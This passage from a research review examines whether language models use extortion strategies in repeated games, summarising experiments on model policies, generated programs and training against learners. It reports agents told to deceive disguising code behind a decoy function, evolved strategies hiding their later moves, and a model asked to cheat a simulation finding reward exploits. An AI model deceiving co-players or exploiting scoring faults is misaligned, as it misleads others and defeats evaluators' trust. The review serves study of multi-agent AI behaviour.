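A language model has no explicit objective function. M-FOS was trained to raise a particular number, whereas a language model told to "maximise your score" may follow the instruction inconsistently or weigh it against other things it has learned. Language models also learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and they show many human biases, so they might avoid or refuse an unequal split that a payoff-maximising agent would accept. They are also so large that the usual methods for training game agents are hard to apply to them. The difference in training would be smaller for a model that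 had extensive reinforcement learning on games or negotiations.

But a language model begins with knowledge of games, bargaining and threats that M-FOS never had, so it might extort without the long training that M-FOS needed.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* casts doubt on whether further prisoner's dilemma experiments with current models can predict how advanced agents will behave. Models are sensitive to framing, often pursue goals weakly, and may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. The article proposes measuring separate properties across many tasks, and distinguishes capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). The properties it lists include how well an agent can predict others' responses, how effectively it uses coercion, and how easily others can exploit it.

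Separate tests of this kind would make a failure to extort easier to interpret. A tester could ask the model to work out a co-player's best reply to a given strategy, or to predict how a learner will change after ten more rounds. If the model can do neither, its failure to extort is weak evidence about its inclinations, and a more capable model might behave differently. If it can do both and still shares the gains equally when told to maximise its score, there is better evidence that it is disposed against extortion. Even then, the Foundation cautions that current models' propensities mostly reflect fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour, so they may be a poor guide to agents trained for other purposes.

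## Do language models extort when they choose the moves?

In the published experiments that prompt language models round by round, none of the measured policies is extortion. Without special instructions, most models cooperate until the other player defects. When told to win or to exploit the other player, most defect in every round. However, many of these experiments could have missed extortion, because they used short games or players that never adapt.

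In a study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 and four other models played ten-round games. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4's play in these games as close to grim trigger, which cooperates until the co-player's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. GPT-4 resumed cooperation when told that the other player could make mistakes.

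Fontana and colleagues came closer to the slope test from the previous section by having Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random, each at a fixed rate. According to Pal and colleagues, Llama 3 also behaved like grim trigger. A grim player scores the same as a constant cooperator it plays against, but it soon becomes a constant defector against anyone who ever defects, which gives a slope of −4 instead of the extorter's 3. An extorter has to make refusing to cooperate unprofitable, but Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rewarded it, often continuing to cooperate with opponents that cooperated less than 30% of the time. Against a constant defector, Llama 2 began cooperating unconditionally after round 50.

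### The policies of five models

Pal and colleagues measured policies directly by asking each of five models what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, with 50 trials per question. In the prompt, they used the conventional payoffs, called the two options L and R, and did not name the game. They told each model that the interaction would last "several rounds" and that its final reward was its total points.

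The table shows how often each model cooperated, with the χ = 3 extorter from the earlier worked example for comparison.

| Player | First round | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
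| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |
| **Extorter, χ = 3** | Either | 85% | 50% | 27% | 0% |

GPT-4o plays grim trigger, and Gemini plays a less forgiving version of win-stay, lose-shift. Claude defects only after the co-player has defected on it, a strategy called Forgiver. GPT-5 falls between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, while Llama plays a generous form of tit-for-tat.

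An extorter with these payoffs sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, sometimes returns to cooperation after defecting on a cooperator, and never cooperates after mutual defection. All five models cooperated in every trial after mutual cooperation, so they failed the first condition. Only GPT-4o met the third condition, and it failed the second.

The next table applies the slope test to these policies. The numbers are long-run averages calculated from the measured probabilities, not payoffs from actual games. The model's average comes first and the co-player's second.

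| Policy | Co-player always defects | Co-player flips a coin | Co-player always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.50, 3.00 | 2.00, 2.83 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.70, 2.18 | 2.54, 1.57 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 0.50 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.50, 3.00 | 2.09, 2.62 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.57, 2.72 | 1.99, 2.86 | 3.00, 3.00 |
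| **Extorter, χ = 3** | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.56, 1.52 | 3.73, 1.91 |

Gemini's policy gives almost the same result as extortion against a coin-flipper. It differs from extortion in the other two columns, where it shares equally with a constant cooperator and lets a constant defector earn more than twice the mutual-defection payoff. The other four policies also share equally with a constant cooperator, so none of the five passes the test.

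Against Claude or GPT-5, a co-player averages 3 points in the long run whether it cooperates or always defects. In a game that will eventually end, it does slightly better by defecting. Accordingly, Pal and colleagues found that only the GPT-4o and Llama policies were still equilibria when the game lasted 100 rounds on average.

### Changing the game

Pal and colleagues also told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. A player can enforce χ = 3 at the first three values. Claude's policy did not change, while Llama switched to grim trigger or a strategy very close to it. Gemini cooperated in the first round less often as the stopping probability rose. The raw counts and the fitted probabilities in the supplement are inconsistent for some of these runs, but neither resembles extortion.

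The cost of cooperating rose step by step across nine further prisoner's dilemmas, and most models became less forgiving as it rose. At the highest cost, Gemini opened with cooperation in only 5 of 50 trials, and GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection in 24, down from 49 at the lowest cost. All five models still cooperated in at least 49 of 50 trials after mutual cooperation.

These experiments, together with the ten versions of the instructions described below, produced 115 fitted memory-one policies for prisoner's dilemmas. None of these policies has all three features of extortion.

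A model might instead extort by a pattern that needs a longer memory, such as defecting every third round. When Pal and colleagues showed the models the last two rounds, all five cooperated in every trial after two rounds of mutual cooperation, which gives no sign of such a pattern. But a policy measured this way depends partly on how much history the prompt contains. With one round shown, Claude always returned to cooperation after defecting on a cooperator. With two rounds shown, it never did so if both players had cooperated just before the defection.

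The five models also played complete games against each other and themselves, with the full history in the prompt. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 behaved differently, defecting in the last round of every game. Defecting in the last round exploits the co-player, but it isn't extortion, because the co-player has no chance to respond.

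Even a model that understood extortion perfectly would have had no reason to use it in these games. In a long game, no co-player can average more than 3 points against any of the five policies in the first table, so steady cooperation was already a best reply.

### Telling a model to win or to exploit

In separate trials, Pal and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to the prompt. The table shows the policies that resulted from the four competitive instructions.

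| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise your own points** | Defects | Mostly defects | Mostly defects | Near win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| **Think about winning** | Defects | Mostly defects | Defects | Near grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| **Get more points than the other** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Almost always defects | Near grim trigger |
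| **Exploit the other as much as possible** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Almost always defects | Almost always defects |

The first instruction asks only for a high score, like the first grade of prompt in the previous section. With this instruction, Gemini cooperated after mutual cooperation in 12 of 50 trials and GPT-4o in 15. Such frequent defection could be the start of an extortion strategy. But neither model ever returned to cooperation after defecting on a cooperator, so in a real game both would soon defect permanently.

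When told to maximise its points, GPT-5 kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. It also cooperated in 38 of 50 trials after mutual defection, so a co-player who always defected would average about 2.73 points per round. The co-player would lose only 0.27 points per round by refusing to cooperate, and GPT-5 would not get a larger share even if the co-player gave in.

The models were instructed to exploit the other agent, which is also the aim of extortion, but they chose the simplest method, constant defection. Constant defection pays best against a co-player that never responds, but one that follows its own interest will soon defect too. The models were not told in the prompt that the other agent would adapt, so defecting was a reasonable way to follow the instruction.

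Pal and colleagues also checked which policies were "rivals", meaning that they never score less than their opponent. Extortion strategies are rivals, but so are constant defection and grim trigger. Every rival among the models' policies in these trials was constant defection, grim trigger, or close to one of them.

Earlier work with GPT-3.5 suggests the same. Phelps and Russell assigned it roles ranging from altruistic to competitive, and it cooperated least in the competitive roles. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 responded to the co-player's moves when its role was altruistic or cooperative. An extorter must also respond to the co-player's moves, but with a selfish aim.

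### Why these measurements could miss extortion

The experiments with five models are the best evidence on policies, but their settings made strict extortion hard to produce. Pal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero where the model allowed it. With the conventional payoffs, a memory-one extorter must cooperate after mutual cooperation with a probability between 50% and 100%. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt cannot do this. The models still gave mixed answers to some questions, so some randomness remained, but 50 repetitions of a nearly deterministic answer are much weaker evidence than 50 independent choices.

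The running-total rule from the previous section needs no randomness, but a model can apply it only if it has a record of more than the last one or two rounds. The complete games provided that history, but they ended after ten rounds, and extortion was not advantageous against any of the co-players in them.

The prompt also asked for a single letter with no explanation, which left models such as GPT-4o little room to compare what the co-player would earn by cooperating and by refusing. GPT-5 was less constrained because it ran at its high reasoning setting, so its failure to extort when told to maximise its points is more informative than GPT-4o's. However, GPT-5 also saw only one previous round.

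### Twenty-five models against fixed opponents

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested far more models and gave them the full history of each game. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models faced 13 programmed opponents, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation and constant defection, but no extorter. The games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the length. A group of 16 mostly cheaper models also played one another.

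Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. The table gives the results for eight models.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Closest simple description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | Tit-for-tat |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 91.7% | 4.1% | Tit-for-tat |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grim trigger |
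| **GPT-5.4** | 64.8% | 4.8% | Partial reciprocity |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grim trigger or partial reciprocity |
| **GPT-5.3** | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocity |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | Reversed reciprocity |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | Constant defection |

These figures alone do not rule out extortion. The χ = 3 extorter cooperates in 64% of rounds against a constant cooperator. Against a coin-flipper, it cooperates 44% of the time after the opponent cooperates and 15% after the opponent defects. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperate close to 64% of the time after an opponent cooperates, and an extorter would cooperate as rarely as these models do after a defection if its opponents defected often.

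But other explanations fit equally well. Affonso pooled the results from ten cooperation games, including public-goods games and a game about sharing a limited resource, so a model that always reciprocated in six and always defected in four could produce a figure of about 60% without extorting in any. Grim trigger also lowers the figure, because it keeps defecting after an opponent returns to cooperating.

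One of the four prisoner's dilemmas raises the temptation payoff to 7 while leaving mutual cooperation at 3. Two players who take turns defecting in that game average 3.5 points each, more than they would get by always cooperating, so defection could be part of a fair arrangement.

The slope test requires both players' payoffs against each opponent, which the paper does not report. It does report that the strongest Claude models always cooperated with a constant cooperator in the conventional game, which means the two players earned equal payoffs. For the other models, a researcher could calculate the missing payoffs from the round-by-round choices in the public dataset. The sample would be small for the nine frontier models, which played each opponent only once per game. The paper's trial counts also conflict, since it gives 54,560 for one of its two designs but only 51,906 for both together.

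Some models defected only at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in round nine and in none in round ten, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1% to 1.5%. Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as building trust and then exploiting it. This isn't extortion, because the co-player can't respond to the last defection, so the player's responses haven't made cooperation worthwhile. A careless analysis could mistake it for mild extortion, because a player who cooperates with a constant cooperator for nine rounds and then defects averages 3.2 points to the other's 2.7, and their gains over mutual defection have a ratio of about 1.3 to one.

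The two largest comparisons produced very different results for Llama 3.3 70B. It cooperated in every round of the complete games run by Pal and colleagues, but in only 19.9% of rounds in Affonso's study, where it cooperated more often after defection than after cooperation. Affonso used a temperature of 1 and a wider range of games and opponents. According to the supplement, the letter standing for cooperation could also change from one round to the next, which may have confused a weaker model about the history. Whatever the cause, the results differ too much to treat either as a stable trait of Llama.

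### Two tournaments

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani entered language models in a tournament against 240 published strategies. They repeated each pairing 20 times. The matches lasted either 50 rounds or an average of 20, longer than in most of this research, and the models' points lead over their opponents grew steadily during them.

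Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so the models must have played another strategy at least some of the time. Grim retaliation, exploitation of weak opponents and extortion would all produce a lead. The paper calls the models nice, but it defines niceness as cooperating in the first round, which an extorter can also do in a long game.

A more precise answer is not possible because Singh and colleagues do not name the models or give their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. In their comparison with human players, they report that the best model cooperated in 81.4% of rounds against fixed opponents and earned a payoff of 4.25. But under the stated payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.37 points per round, even if the opponent always cooperates. The paper also contradicts itself about whether models adapt faster than people.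 Its conclusion that models often favour exploitative adjustments over lasting mutual benefit is therefore weak evidence of extortion or any other policy.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments with five cheaper or older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before each move, the model received the payoffs, the probability that the game would end, up to 20 earlier moves and an instruction to maximise its total score. It then explained its reasoning and chose a move. The ten programmed opponents included a Bayesian player, which estimated what strategy it was facing and chose the best reply. Of the ten, it was the closest to a co-player that an extorter could influence, although extortion was not one of the strategies it considered.

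Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models cooperated more, and Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving. Gemini's behaviour sounds most like extortion, but the description fits win-stay, lose-shift just as well, because that strategy also keeps defecting against a constant cooperator once it has started.

Short games limited what these tournaments could show. With stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, games lasted about ten, four and 1.3 rounds on average. Extortion with χ = 3 is possible at 10% and 25%, but measuring it takes hundreds of rounds. At 75%, no extortion factor is enforceable. Payne and Alloui-Cros estimated how often each model cooperated after each of the four outcomes, but Pal and colleagues point out that the models saw up to 20 rounds of history, so these estimates are averages over many situations, not memory-one policies.

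One published explanation shows a gap in Gemini's reasoning. In the fourth round against generous tit-for-tat, Gemini wrote that its opponent had defected twice and seemed likely to do so again. It chose to defect because the game might end soon. But generous tit-for-tat defects only in response to a defection, so Gemini's own moves had caused the behaviour it was predicting. An extorter has to recognise this connection between its moves and its opponent's. A single example cannot show how often Gemini's explanations missed this connection.

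*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* use software to classify strategies under different stakes and in different languages. According to Pal and colleagues, the classifier in the first paper estimates how closely ten rounds of play resemble tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift, constant cooperation and constant defection. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large varied with the payoffs and with the language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese. The classifier could not have detected extortion, because it would have assigned an extorter to one of these four categories.

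### Would a model give in to an extorter?

These studies report no results for language models against extortion strategies. The 240 opponents in the tournament by Singh and colleagues may have included some, since such strategies are common in published collections, but the paper gives no separate scores for them. So it is unknown whether a model would notice the extortion, and whether it would give in or retaliate.

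If a model never adapts, we can use the policies Pal and colleagues measured to predict its long-run result against the χ = 3 extorter. The table shows the prediction for each policy.

| Victim's policy | Victim cooperates | Victim's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 1.64 | 2.91 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 64% | 1.61 | 2.83 |
| **GPT-5** | 58% | 1.59 | 2.76 |
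| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 26% | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Always cooperates** | 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An extorter would score more than its victim against four of the five policies, but it wouldn't score more than the 3 points from fair cooperation against any of them, because the models answer defection with defection too often. They don't need to recognise extortion to do this. GPT-4o's grim policy resists extortion completely, but it leaves both players with 1 point.

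If a model learned during the game that cooperating raised its score, its play would move towards the last row of the table. Frequent cooperation with an extorter could therefore be a sign that the model had found its best reply.

Instructions also affect how easily a model can be exploited. When Pal and colleagues added "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", Claude and GPT-4o cooperated after every outcome. With "Be a saint", every model except Llama did the same. Always cooperating would give an extorter its full surplus and a constant defector even more. Telling a model not to exploit others can therefore leave it open to exploitation, unless it is also told how to respond to a co-player that defects.

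In chicken, a player can extort by always going straight. Affonso included two versions of the game and found that 20 of the 25 models took the risky option in less than 9% of rounds, so these models rarely tried to force the other driver to swerve. They would probably also swerve if an opponent were committed to going straight, and swerving is the best reply to that opponent.

### One-off decisions and newer models

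A model's choice in a one-off game is weak evidence of how it will play a repeated one. Pal and colleagues gave their five models a one-off prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the repeated game. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials, although each had cooperated in the first round of all 50 trials of the repeated game. Gemini cooperated in 8 of the one-off trials and Llama in all 50.

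The same difference limits what can be learned from GT-HarmBench, a benchmark of 2,009 scenarios based on game theory. Separate scenarios can show how often a model chooses the harmful or selfish option and how the description of a situation affects that choice. Testing whether the model would reward a co-player for giving in or punish it for refusing requires later rounds. A model that often chooses selfishly in the benchmark could extort, always defect or cooperate in the ordinary way if the same scenario were repeated.

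The newest models in these four studies are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released before Affonso's paper appeared in April 2026. The memory-one policies were measured in older models, and the two tournaments date from 2025.

Extrapolating to those models is risky because cooperation rates have changed sharply between versions. Affonso found that the rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but was 48.4% in GPT-5.4. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. A newer model may also be better at predicting how its co-player will respond, which matters more for extortion than how often the model cooperates overall.

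## Do language models write extorting strategies when asked for a whole strategy?

In the experiments so far, no model has clearly written an extorting strategy. When asked for aggressive strategies, models mostly write programs that split the gains almost evenly with a cooperative opponent, or that take more but don't make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent. A few sets of programs look mildly extorting on average, but there are other possible explanations.

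Asking for a whole strategy removes some obstacles models face when choosing one move at a time. The model can work out a conditional rule before the game starts, and it doesn't have to spot patterns in a long list of past moves. If the rule involves chance, a program can draw the random numbers, which language models do badly on their own. Willis and colleagues point out that people can also inspect and test such a program before deciding whether to use it.

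A program also commits its author to one rule for the whole game. This helps an extorter, because extortion works only if the co-player adjusts to the extorter and the extorter doesn't adjust in return. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) applies extortion strategies to computer security, where a defender benefits from committing to a strategy before the attacker finds the best reply to it. But the model writes its rule without having seen the co-player, so the program can adapt only in ways the model planned for.

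### What an extorting rule would look like

The χ = 3 strategy derived earlier translates into four short instructions, each based on the outcome of the last round.

| Last round | Instruction | What the model would have to realise |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | Cooperate 11 times in 13 | Occasional unprovoked defections pay if the co-player still does better by cooperating |
| **Only the co-player defected** | Flip a coin | Defection has to bring retaliation, though not every time |
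| **Only you defected** | Cooperate about one time in four | A co-player that cooperates has to get something back |
| **Both defected** | Defect | A co-player that refuses to cooperate must gain nothing by it |

The exact fractions matter little. A model that rounded the four probabilities to 85%, 50%, 25% and 0% would still gain between 3.1 and 3.5 times as much as any co-player who cooperates at random.

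The third instruction is probably the hardest to come up with. A player that has just defected on a cooperator has earned 5 points, so returning to cooperation makes sense only if the co-player will change its behaviour in response. Writing the instruction therefore requires assuming an adaptive co-player and comparing what it would earn by cooperating with what it would earn by refusing. It also requires limiting the extorter's demands, because a constant cooperator earns more than 1 point per round only if the extorter defects in less than two-thirds of the rounds.

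### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language. Each request specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and used one of three styles:

- **Default** explained the game and asked for a strategy.
- **Refine** did the same, then had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it.
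- **Prose** hid the game behind a story, such as a trade negotiation, and had the model convert its plan into a strategy for the game afterwards.

Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of attitude and style, for a total of 450 across the two models. GPT-4o turned them into Python programs. For each model and style, the 75 programs played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds with the conventional payoffs, and Willis and colleagues ran each tournament 20 times.

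The cooperative and neutral programs mostly resembled tit-for-tat, while the aggressive ones typically opened with a defection. Claude's programs often compared their running score with the opponent's. The running-total rule for extortion described earlier makes a similar comparison, but counts the opponent's gains three times. But some of Claude's aggressive programs tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection, which a strict extorter never does.

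Willis and colleagues observed that both models seemed to recognise the structure of the game behind the stories and drew on strategies from game theory. But the story could affect whether a model complied. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers sharing their findings, but not after the setting changed to commercial engineering. A model's failure to produce an extorting strategy could therefore reflect unwillingness in a particular setting rather than inability.

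### Do the aggressive programs extort?

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. In each case, the same model or another model from the same company also wrote the code. The payoffs from the two studies allow a rough test for extortion. An extorting program should earn clearly more than a cooperative opponent, and that opponent should earn more than an aggressive one would against the same program.

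The table shows the results of this test for eight of the 18 combinations of model and prompt style. The last column is the aggressive program's gain over mutual defection divided by the cooperative opponent's gain, calculated from the published averages.

| Model and prompt | Aggressive program against a cooperative one | Cooperative opponent | Aggressive opponent | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
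| **GPT-4o, Default** | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.81 | 2.0 |
| **GPT-4o, Refine** | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.20 | 1.0 |
| **GPT-4o, Prose** | 2.29 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.2 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose** | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose** | 1.92 | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine** | 2.29 | 1.47 | 1.49 | 2.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose** | 1.80 | 0.99 | 1.29 | No gain for opponent |

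GPT-4o's Default programs gained twice as much as their cooperative opponents, but those opponents would have earned more by being aggressive too, so this is opportunistic defection rather than extortion. Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose programs exploited cooperative opponents in the broad sense, leaving them slightly below the mutual-defection payoff.

Nine of the 18 combinations split the gains almost evenly, with a ratio of 1.1 or less. In another four, the aggressive programs took more, but a cooperative opponent did no better than an aggressive one. The remaining five show both signs of extortion, and the Prose programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 show them most strongly.

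Even there, the averages don't prove that any single program extorts. If one match in 12 paired a constant defector with a constant cooperator, and the players split the gains evenly in all the others, the averages could be the same as those for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though no program made it worthwhile for its opponent to accept an unequal split. The test also compares only the kinds of opponent in the tournament, so it can't show that cooperation was the best possible reply.

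None of the aggressive sets averaged 3 points or more against cooperative programs, but this isn't evidence against extortion. The χ = 3 extorter ends up in mutual defection against tit-for-tat, so it would also have scored poorly against many of these opponents. Both studies released their programs, so applying the slope test to each one would show whether any of them extorts, without new queries to a language model.

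### Which programs spread

Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. In each generation, every player played all the others, using a randomly chosen program that matched its attitude. A copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, then replaced another player chosen at random. The process ended when only one attitude remained.

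When runs started with equal numbers of each type of player, aggressive players took over in 14% of runs with GPT-4o's Default programs and 4% with Claude's, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players were aggressive at the start, they took over in 66% of runs with GPT-4o's programs and 36% with Claude's, compared with 67% expected by chance. Aggressive players usually did better when each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Willis and colleagues suggest that such errors make deliberate defection harder to recognise and punish.

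Zúñiga Bolívar found a similar bias towards cooperation in the newer models, but with large differences between them. When aggressive strategies started in the majority and moves were subject to error, they took over in 77% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose programs and 52% with GPT-5.4 Mini's Default programs. The simulations measure overall success and cannot detect extortion, because extorters also tend to do worse once they start meeting each other.

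Having models criticize and refine their own programs generally made the aggressive ones more successful, which Willis and colleagues consider a potential danger. GPT-4o's refined programs improved by cooperating more, which raised both players' scores and almost eliminated the inequality. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive programs instead took a larger share after refinement. Their average against cooperative programs rose from 1.24 to 2.29, while their opponents' average rose only from 1.24 to 1.47.

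It is harder to extort any one player in a larger group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models for selfish or collective strategies in games with up to 256 players. Each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so no strategy could single out one co-player for reward or punishment. When simulated users copied the more successful strategies, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups through free-riding, which does not require extortion, and everyone got poor results.

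### Programs that read each other's code

A threat or promise is more credible if the other side can check the code behind it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models in games where each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input. Two agents, both running Kimi K2, wrote programs for a ten-round match, saw each other's code and the results, and then wrote new programs for the next match. Each pairing played ten series of ten matches. The games were Coin Game and the prisoner's dilemma with conventional payoffs.

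If an extorter's code is visible, the victim's program could verify that refusing earns only the mutual-defection payoff and that the extorter's rule will stay the same until the match ends. Cooperating is then clearly the best reply within that match. A victim that can't see the code has to infer the rule from the extorter's moves and may hope that refusing will change it.

However, the extorter can rewrite its program between matches, so its opponent can still gain by refusing. With the long-run averages for χ = 3, an opponent that refuses scores more over ten matches than one that gives in, if the extorter switches to a fair program after at most five matches.

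The victim can also commit itself, and a classic example is a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, they are in a program equilibrium, because neither can gain by submitting a different one. An extorter facing this program gets only mutual defection, so it does better by submitting the same program, which makes both players cooperate.

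Requiring identical code is fragile, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for programs that cooperate with similar code. Two agents wrote their programs without coordinating. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

These commitments work only if the other side understands the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed models 239 published strategies and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed, but models did worse on strategies that used randomness. Extortion strategies are often random, and over ten rounds they can look like cooperators. If the χ = 3 extorter opened by cooperating, it would cooperate in all ten rounds about 22%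 of the time.

### What the deceptive agents did

In the main experiment, one type of agent was told to maximise its score, and another was told to do so as cooperatively as possible. A third was allowed to mislead its opponent whenever that helped its score, including through the logic or presentation of its code.

The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. All three types earned the most when playing cooperative agents, which lost a few points to the other two types. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit a weakness in the opponent's previous program. That count includes any attempt to take advantage, so it doesn't separate extortion from ordinary exploitation.

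The agents' programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. The prompts also stated the number of rounds, so this was not a favourable setting for discovering extortion.

One deceptive agent in Coin Game planned in detail how to exploit its opponent. It noticed that the opponent always headed for the most attractive coin, and decided to predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own. It also planned to disguise this look-ahead as a simple rule and hide it behind a decoy function. The finished program looked one move ahead but left out the decoy.

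This is deception but not extortion, because the agent chose the best reply to an opponent it treated as fixed. An extorter would have made cooperation the most profitable change the opponent could make to its program after the match.

Repeated rewriting may produce longer plans. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, five models improved their Python strategies over many tournaments against a changing collection of strong programs. Some of the resulting strategies disguised what they would do later, induced the opponent to cooperate and then profited from that cooperation. This resembles M-FOS's exploitation of slow learners more than strict extortion, because the gain in the final phase comes from an opponent that has not yet responded. The models also received feedback from earlier tournaments, so their success is weaker evidence of what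 they could write at the first attempt.

### Exploiting a co-player or the environment

A program can also score well without taking anything from another player. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for two grid games with ten agents. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents give up reward to clean a river. After each trial, the model revised its program using either the average reward alone or that reward plus measures such as equality and how long the resources lasted.

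The extra measures helped most in Cleanup. With them, Gemini's programs collected 2.75 points per time step for the whole group, compared with 1.79 without them, and the rewards were more equal. A low reward could mean that too many or too few agents were cleaning, and the extra measures helped show which.

These results are weak evidence about extortion because all ten agents ran the same program. The model's task was to raise their average reward, and a program could not do that by taking points from its own copies. Some agents could still do more of the cleaning than others, but any such inequality came from their shared plan, not from one player pressuring another.

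In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat the simulation. It found five, and the most effective raised the reward to as much as 59 times its normal level. Gallego saw no such cheating in the main experiments, where the prompts did not ask for it.

Cheating of this kind exploits faults in the environment to change the game or its scoring, and it can work whatever the other players decide. Extortion follows the rules and depends entirely on the co-player's response. Fairness measures may not distinguish the two, because the cheating programs also improved the scores for social outcomes. Testers therefore have to check that a program followed the rules before treating a high score as evidence about how it deals with other players.

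## Can language models be trained to extort, and does the skill carry over?

Researchers have trained language models to exploit co-players that learn, but the clearest result in the prisoner's dilemma is exploitation in the broad sense, not strict extortion. There is also little evidence that a model trained against one learner could exploit another, or do so in a different game. Training, unlike a prompt, gives a model feedback on how its moves change the co-player.

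### How ShapeLLM works

ShapeLLM, which Garcia Segura and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Both players are copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. One is the shaper and the other is a naive learner. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The two models play an episode of 20 rounds, in five games at once.
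2. The naive learner updates its weights to raise its payoff from that episode.
3. After five episodes, which make up a trial, the shaper updates its weights to raise its total payoff over all 100 rounds.

As with M-FOS, the shaper can therefore profit from giving up points in early episodes.

Each prompt contains the two actions, the payoffs, and an instruction to answer with a single letter. It doesn't name the game or state a goal, so the shaper's aim comes entirely from its training reward. The learner's prompt adds only the last round's moves. The shaper's prompt also gives how many times each outcome has occurred since the trial began, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". If the CC and DC counts start rising faster, the learner has become more cooperative. The counts don't show the order of the earlier rounds, but they keep the prompt short.

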